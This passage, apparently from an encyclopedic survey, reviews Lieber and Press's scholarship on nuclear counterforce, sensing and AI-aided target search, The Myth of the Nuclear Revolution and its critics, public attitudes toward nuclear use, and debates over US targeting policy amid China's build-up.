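The zeros are averages, and they depend heavily on reliability. If warheads never miss and 90 percent of missiles work, three warheads per silo leave an average of 0.2 silos out of 200, which means nearly one chance in five that at least one survives. If 80 percent of missiles work, the traditional assumption, the average is 1.6. Lieber and Press present the figures as the output of a model and a guide to the trend. The model leaves out the attacker's skill, the quality of its intelligence, and the possibility that the victim will launch its missiles before the warheads arrive, which could save a silo-based force however accurate the attack.

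### Fallout

A strike on silos would once have killed huge numbers of civilians. In the 2007 correspondence, Wirtz cited an older estimate that the immediate effects of a "limited" attack on Soviet strategic forces could kill or injure 25 to 54 million people. Lieber and Press say fallout used to be the main obstacle to a nuclear strike with few casualties. An explosion near the ground sucks up debris, which mixes with radioactive material and drifts downwind.

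An explosion high enough to avoid this can still destroy a hard target if the weapon is small and very accurate. For a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, Lieber and Press calculated a maximum yield of 0.35 kilotons, equivalent to 350 tons of TNT. For a shelter a third as strong, the maximum is 50 kilotons.

They used Defense Department software that models fallout to compare the two ways of attacking five hypothetical sites around the edges of North Korea. The traditional attack used ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level. The alternative used twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding in the air. Both had a better than 95 percent chance of destroying each target. In the model, the traditional attack killed millions of people across the Korean Peninsula. The alternative killed about as many as conventional operations might, if the sites were outside cities.

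Wind could change the details, but the contrast is so large that it should hold in any weather. The accuracy is less certain. Lieber and Press wrote that a bomb this small would need a median miss distance of 10 to 15 meters to be highly effective against hard targets, and thought that the new B61-12 bomb could probably achieve this. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, put that bomb's accuracy at perhaps 30 meters. By the formula, four bombs with 30-meter accuracy are as effective as one with 15-meter accuracy.

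### Sensors against concealment

Finding hidden weapons is harder to model than hitting silos. Lieber and Press describe five trends in sensing. Sensors now operate from drones, undersea vehicles and devices hidden on the ground, as well as from satellites and aircraft. They collect more kinds of signal, including vapors leaking from distant facilities. They can watch a place continuously, whereas early spy planes took snapshots. Their resolution has also improved. The first American spy satellite could detect objects about 25 feet across, and commercial satellites can now detect objects one foot across. Images that once took days or weeks to reach an analyst now arrive almost immediately.

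The evidence on submarines is historical. For long periods of the Cold War, the United States located and even followed Soviet missile submarines, which many experts then considered invulnerable. Lieber and Press also call submarines and other hidden forces "fail deadly," because if an enemy learns how to find them, they can become exposed almost overnight, and their owner may not know. But Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, objected that secrecy hides the present state of the contest, so the article can show how vulnerable submarines were and might become, but not how vulnerable they are now.

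Lieber and Press studied how much of North Korea's road network remote sensors could cover, and concluded that the country's mobile missile launchers were vulnerable to detection and attack. That would be a great change from 1991, when the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. But besides watching the roads, an attacker must tell launchers from trucks and strike the launchers before they move. Lieber and Press acknowledged in a footnote that the results cannot be applied directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China, and Ludvik thought that readers could easily come away with an exaggerated impression.

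He also pointed out that small arsenals have always been vulnerable, yet no crisis between a small nuclear power and a stronger one has ended in a disarming strike. Alliances, norms, geography and fear of conventional retaliation all held attackers back. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged the article in a published correspondence, *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), to which Lieber and Press contributed. Lieber and Press later reworked the article as a chapter of their book.

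### Artificial intelligence

The 2017 article lists artificial intelligence among other improving technologies. Press said more about it in the 2023 chapter, which he wrote alone for a volume from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. He wrote that AI was already being used to search for mobile nuclear weapons, and that it helps analysts sort raw intelligence and pick out hidden or moving targets from background noise. He expects the systems to improve as developers train them on more recordings of submarines and missile launchers.

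He also warned against judging each new sensor by itself. During the Cold War, American forces learned where Soviet submarines usually went, placed sensors along the way and practiced following them. AI would be one more part of such a system, and a weak sensor may be useful if it only has to narrow the area the others search.

Edward Geist asks in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) whether the hiding side could use AI equally well to deceive the sensors. Press answers that even skeptics concede that the operators of nuclear forces will be less confident that their weapons are safe. That may be true, but deception would also make the attacker less confident, and a government that cannot tell launchers from decoys has a strong reason not to strike.

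Press argues that AI helps countries hunt for their rivals' nuclear weapons, but he does not predict that it will let one country disarm another. To do that, an attacker would have to reliably locate and destroy the weapons that its rival hides on submarines, trucks and aircraft, according to Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike*. Press thinks that countries can still build a survivable deterrent by combining mobile weapons with hardened ones, without adopting a policy of launching on warning or expanding their arsenals enough to set off an arms race.

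## The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution: the argument and its critics

By the 1980s, the leading theory of nuclear politics held that nobody could hope to win a war between two countries with large, secure nuclear arsenals. Most scholars, including Green in *The Revolution that Failed*, call it the theory of the nuclear revolution. Its main texts include Robert Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* and an article by Kenneth Waltz, according to H-Diplo (2025).

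The theory of the nuclear revolution starts from the fact that nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, easy to deliver, and so destructive that a dozen surviving weapons could ruin the country that attacked first. Two countries with survivable arsenals are therefore in a stalemate. Extra weapons add nothing to their security, and the two countries have much less need for allies or strategic territory. Jervis added that the side defending the status quo usually cares more about the outcome, so challenges should be rare. Waltz even welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons, which few others did.

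Lieber and Press agree that nuclear weapons are a major reason there has been no great-power war since 1945, after at least five in the previous century. But they note that nuclear-armed states have kept racing for better weapons, building alliances and competing for territory. Earlier scholars blamed this competition on bureaucratic politics or muddled thinking. Lieber and Press doubt that leaders could have misunderstood their situation for 75 years, so they look for good reasons for states to compete.

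They didn't set out to attack the theory. In the acknowledgments of *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Lieber and Press recall a day-long workshop at the University of Chicago where colleagues criticized every chapter of a manuscript with a much narrower frame. The colleagues realized that it was really a critique of the theory of the nuclear revolution, and slowly convinced them. Cornell University Press published the book in June 2020 with the subtitle *Power Politics in the Atomic Age*. (Dartmouth's page on Press gives a different subtitle.)

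### How much is enough

If a handful of bombs makes a country safe, the competition should end soon after it builds them. Lieber and Press identify four views of how much retaliatory power it takes to deter an attack, and test those views against the growth of the Soviet arsenal. The dates come from Craig and Amadae's (2021) review of the book, in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*.

| View | What deters an attack | When Soviet forces reached this level |
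|---|---|---|
| Existential deterrence | The mere possibility of nuclear retaliation | 1950–55 |
| Minimum deterrence | A plausible chance that some weapons get through | 1956–60 |
| Assured retaliation | Near-certain retaliation against several cities | 1962–64 |
| Assured destruction | Certain retaliation that destroys the attacker's society | 1965–90 |

The Soviet Union needed more than a decade after its first bomb to build a force that could reliably retaliate. Even in the early 1950s, when the Soviet force was highly vulnerable, the United States was notably restrained toward it in peacetime. But because the Soviet force was small, American planners prepared a huge disarming strike in case war broke out. From this history, Lieber and Press conclude that a country with a vulnerable arsenal is less likely to be attacked, but that a war, if it comes, will be far more destructive for that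 country.

War plans are better evidence of what a government prepared to do than of what its leaders would have done. Craig and Amadae object that Lieber and Press treat military planners and political leaders as one actor. The American military planned to win a nuclear war throughout the Cold War, they write, yet the United States made major concessions in the Berlin and Cuban crises despite its massive superiority. Lieber and Press can answer that their claim covers only what happens once fighting starts, when a small arsenal fails to protect its owner, and that neither crisis went that far.

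China's behavior is harder for Lieber and Press to explain. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and kept a small, vulnerable force for about half a century. If vulnerability is as dangerous as they believe, it should have started its current build-up much sooner.

### Whether stalemate lasts

Lieber and Press also argue that a country can escape from stalemate. When the Soviet Union finally had a survivable force, the United States worked for decades to find and target it. The Soviets learned in the late 1960s that American forces were tracking their missile submarines, and needed more than ten years to counter this. For its argument about the present day, the book relies on the models of accuracy and sensing from the 2017 article.

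Its forecast that arsenals will become more vulnerable is a deduction from those models and from the nature of the contest. Countries that hunt for an enemy's nuclear weapons are usually richer than the countries hiding them. The hiders must also defend against many technologies at once, and their remedies can backfire. For example, a submarine that stops communicating is harder to find but easier for an enemy to cut off from its commanders.

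Charles Glaser disputes the forecast. His 2025 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, which shares the main title of Lieber and Press's *The End of MAD?*, introduces a set of studies on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defense. Glaser concludes from these studies that American prospects for limiting the damage from a major rival's retaliation are "poor and declining." If he is right, a government that spends heavily to escape an inescapable stalemate is making a mistake. Lieber and Press had set out to explain such spending without attributing it to mistakes. Glaser's conclusion concerns major powers, however, and leaves open whether the United States could disarm North Korea.

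Craig and Amadae find it contradictory to say that MAD existed from 1965 to 1990 when the United States adopted a war-fighting strategy in the 1970s. Glaser's description of MAD as a condition, not a strategy, helps answer this objection, because a country can be in a condition and try to get out of it. But Craig and Amadae also argue that Washington changed its strategy for political reasons and that no new Soviet capability prompted the change, which is a problem for an explanation based on the military balance. They fault Lieber and Press for leaving out the American debate over war-fighting.

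### Why a losing side might use nuclear weapons

In a nuclear stalemate, an enemy may decide it can safely start a conventional war, because responding with nuclear weapons would be suicidal. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Lieber and Press think a country facing a stronger conventional army can still deter an attack by threatening limited nuclear strikes that would shock the attacker into a cease-fire. They call this coercive nuclear escalation.

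Lieber and Press reason mostly by deduction. Suppose a ruler whose army is collapsing expects prison or death when the capital falls. A nuclear strike on an enemy port might have a one-in-five chance of stopping the war and a four-in-five chance of making things far worse. That is a terrible bet for the country, but the ruler has no other way to escape prison or death. Lieber and Press compare this choice to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941. Japan's leaders knew that fighting a country with an economy ten times as large would probably end badly, but they thought the American oil embargo made defeat certain.

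In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2013), Lieber and Press draw historical support for their argument from nuclear doctrine. They point out that NATO planned for coercive escalation from the mid-1960s until the end of the Cold War because it believed it would lose a conventional war in Europe. Pakistan now makes the same threat against India, and Russia says it needs short-range nuclear weapons to offset NATO's conventional strength. Israel expects to win its wars but keeps the option in reserve.

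These examples show that weaker states prepare to escalate, but not that a leader would go through with it, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Still, the preparations alone can explain some of the competition. To threaten several limited strikes, a country needs a varied arsenal that can survive weeks of conventional bombing, which is much more than it would need to destroy a few cities.

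Paul Avey offers the most developed objection in *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books critical of the theory. He argues that leaders in a stalemate avoid conventional war because it could turn nuclear without anyone deciding that it should. In a crisis both sides put their forces on alert, which makes false alarms, accidents and unauthorized launches more likely. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy learned that an American U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace.

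Lieber and Press doubt that this fear does much to deter attacks, because countries without nuclear weapons have repeatedly attacked countries that had them. Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain in 1982, and Iraq fired 42 missiles at Israeli cities in 1991. Avey replies that such wars are a poor test, because a nuclear-armed country has little reason to put its arsenal on alert when its enemy has no nuclear weapons. Craig and Amadae similarly argue that the theory predicts peace only between nuclear powers.

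The critics are right on this exchange, but the remaining evidence is thin. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. Avey says the risk of accidental escalation was low because the fighting was remote and the two governments could communicate clearly. That explanation is plausible, but one war can't establish it. Lieber and Press's argument also supports Avey's, since the competition they describe keeps nuclear forces at the level of readiness that he thinks makes leaders cautious.

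### Is the competition rational?

Avey's other objection is that nuclear states compete to very different degrees. British and French policies fit the theory of the nuclear revolution fairly well. The United States has the safest homeland of any nuclear power, yet no country except the Soviet Union and later Russia has matched the size and scope of its forces. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that states build large arsenals because they face conventional threats. Commitments to weaker allies partly explain the large American arsenal, but that explanation attributes it to a choice of foreign policy as much as to nuclear weapons.

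Craig and Amadae go further and reject the inference that a policy must be rational if a government follows it for decades, citing America's thirty-year refusal to recognize communist China and its long war in Vietnam. These examples show that persistence alone proves little, not that nuclear competition was irrational, and Craig and Amadae don't claim otherwise. Lieber and Press therefore need records of why officials wanted the weapons. They have such evidence for the 1950s, but their case for today rests more on capabilities.

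Another part of the review does not address the book's argument. Lieber and Press write that enemies annihilated whole societies long before 1945, as Rome did Carthage. Craig and Amadae answer that Rome chose to destroy Carthage, whereas a general nuclear war would wreck even countries that nobody wished to punish. British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told President Eisenhower in 1959 that eight bombs would finish the United Kingdom. Craig and Amadae are right to call this revolutionary. But Lieber and Press also say that nuclear war could destroy winner and loser alike, and they ask why states still compete under that threat.

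The latest criticism is about whether a nuclear advantage is worth having. In the Stimson Center paper *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue that once a country can retaliate, more capability adds no security. They cite a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann in which states with a nuclear monopoly succeeded in 16 percent of their coercive threats, compared with 33 percent for states without nuclear weapons.

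Preble and Ruiz mainly criticize Matthew Kroenig, who believes that nuclear superiority helps a country win crises. Their criticism also applies to Lieber and Press's 2007 claim that American primacy made Khrushchev back down over Berlin. It applies less to the book, because Preble and Ruiz limit themselves to deterring a nuclear attack on one's own homeland. The book's argument about coercive escalation concerns conventional wars, often in defense of allies, where Preble and Ruiz admit that credibility is a much harder problem.

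Preble and Ruiz also say that Lieber and Press merely observed American primacy in 2006 but had come to favor nuclear advantages by 2020. The change had come by 2013, when Lieber and Press wrote that it would be "reckless" for the United States to face nuclear-armed enemies without a full set of modern counterforce weapons.

The book also drew praise. In an endorsement for the publisher, University of Chicago political scientist John Mearsheimer called it the most important book on nuclear strategy since the Cold War. Vieluf (2021), in *Review*, agreed with its analysis but not its case against nuclear abolition. Lieber and Press think that abolition would bring back conventional wars, and with them races to rebuild nuclear weapons. Vieluf replies that only tremendous luck has prevented a nuclear catastrophe so far.

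### The survey on the nuclear taboo

Moral restraint might also keep leaders from using nuclear weapons. Sauer cited the nuclear taboo in arguing against Lieber and Press in 2007, and they replied that no one had measured it. Press later tried to measure it with Scott Sagan of Stanford and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), an account of their working paper, explained that a real taboo should hold even when breaking it would be useful.

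In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino gave Americans a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and the United States could attack the site with nuclear or conventional weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance was 90, 70 or 45 percent, depending on the version. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally effective, and about half did when the conventional strike was half as likely to work. Press and his colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

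Later experiments found similar attitudes. Schwartz (2024) extended the study to how people react when a foreign country uses nuclear weapons. In surveys in the United States and India described by Lawfare, between 37 and 54 percent supported a nuclear attack, and support was no lower when an ally or partner carried it out. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider retaliation. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which uses versions of an Iran war scenario by Sagan and Valentino, reports that preferences depend heavily on context and personality.

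Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictional scenarios leave out real political stakes. They ran an experiment before the 2016 presidential election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. A larger limitation is that the surveys measure public opinion, not the views of the presidents and generals who make the decisions. The results suggest that voters wouldn't necessarily stop a leader who thought a nuclear strike would work, but can't show that a leader would order one.

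### China's build-up and American targeting

In April 2023 Lieber and Press addressed policy in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*. China was on course to increase its deployed warheads from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and the Pentagon expected at least 1,500 by 2035. Lieber and Press considered a joint Russian and Chinese attack very unlikely. They worried more about what planners call the "third man in": after absorbing a Russian strike and retaliating, the United States might have too little left to deter China. Knowing this, the United States might hesitate to retaliate against Russia at all.

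American planning rules make the problem worse. Since 2013 the United States has aimed its nuclear weapons only at military targets, even in retaliation for an attack on its cities. Lieber and Press estimate that a force of 1,000 weapons might be enough to guarantee that 100 survive to strike enemy cities. Destroying hundreds of hardened military sites would take many more surviving weapons, and each new Chinese silo adds a target. Lieber and Press expected that if the rules stayed the same, the United States would load one or two thousand extra warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers, and Russia and China would respond.

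Lieber and Press proposed a hybrid policy. The United States would keep its counterforce weapons for limited attacks and for enemies with small arsenals, such as North Korea. It would deter a massive attack on American or allied cities by threatening enemy cities with about 100 warheads. The policy would work with the forces that Washington already had or planned. They called the existing rule "a costly fiction," because many military targets are inside cities and attacks on hardened sites would spread fallout.

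Several former defense officials attacked the idea at a symposium in November 2023, which the National Institute for Public Policy published as *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for "Tripolar" Deterrence* (2024). Keith Payne argued that deterrence must threaten what the enemy values most, which for Moscow means its armed forces and political control. He also said lawful counterforce strikes would kill far fewer civilians than attacks on cities. John Harvey said threats against populations are less credible and violate the law of armed conflict.

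Some of this criticism does not apply to Lieber and Press, who would keep counterforce options for everything short of a catastrophic attack. The number of casualties, which is also disputed, depends on the targets. In their 2017 model, strikes on isolated North Korean sites with accurate, low-yield weapons caused few deaths, but that is weak evidence about casualties from strikes on command posts in Moscow.

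Payne's doubts about the arms race are more serious. He noted that Russia and China had been expanding their forces for years while the United States largely had not. Lieber and Press could reply that American sensors and conventional weapons kept improving, which gave both countries a reason to build. But the hybrid policy would keep and gradually improve those capabilities. It removes a reason for the American arsenal to grow, but the threat that makes China build more, on their own theory, would remain.

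Later in 2023 Lieber and Press returned to escalation by the weaker side in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Return of Nuclear Escalation," arguing that America's adversaries have adopted NATO's old strategy. In 2013 they had described three options for Washington. It could avoid wars with nuclear-armed enemies, though its alliances might draw it into them. It could plan limited campaigns, though wars are hard to contain. Or it could improve its counterforce weapons, so that a losing dictator would choose a comfortable exile rather than gamble on nuclear escalation.

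Critics argued that conventional weapons were now accurate enough for this last task. Lieber and Press answered that the largest American conventional bomb has the power of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, while the smallest nuclear one has the power of about 300 tons. They said this extra power leaves a margin for jamming, bad weather or a target that has moved.

Avey raises the separate danger of accidents. A dictator who fears a disarming strike has reason to disperse his weapons early and let junior officers fire them, which raises the chance of a launch that nobody ordered. Lieber and Press acknowledge that counterforce is no "solution," because a determined country with enough time can make its forces much harder to destroy.
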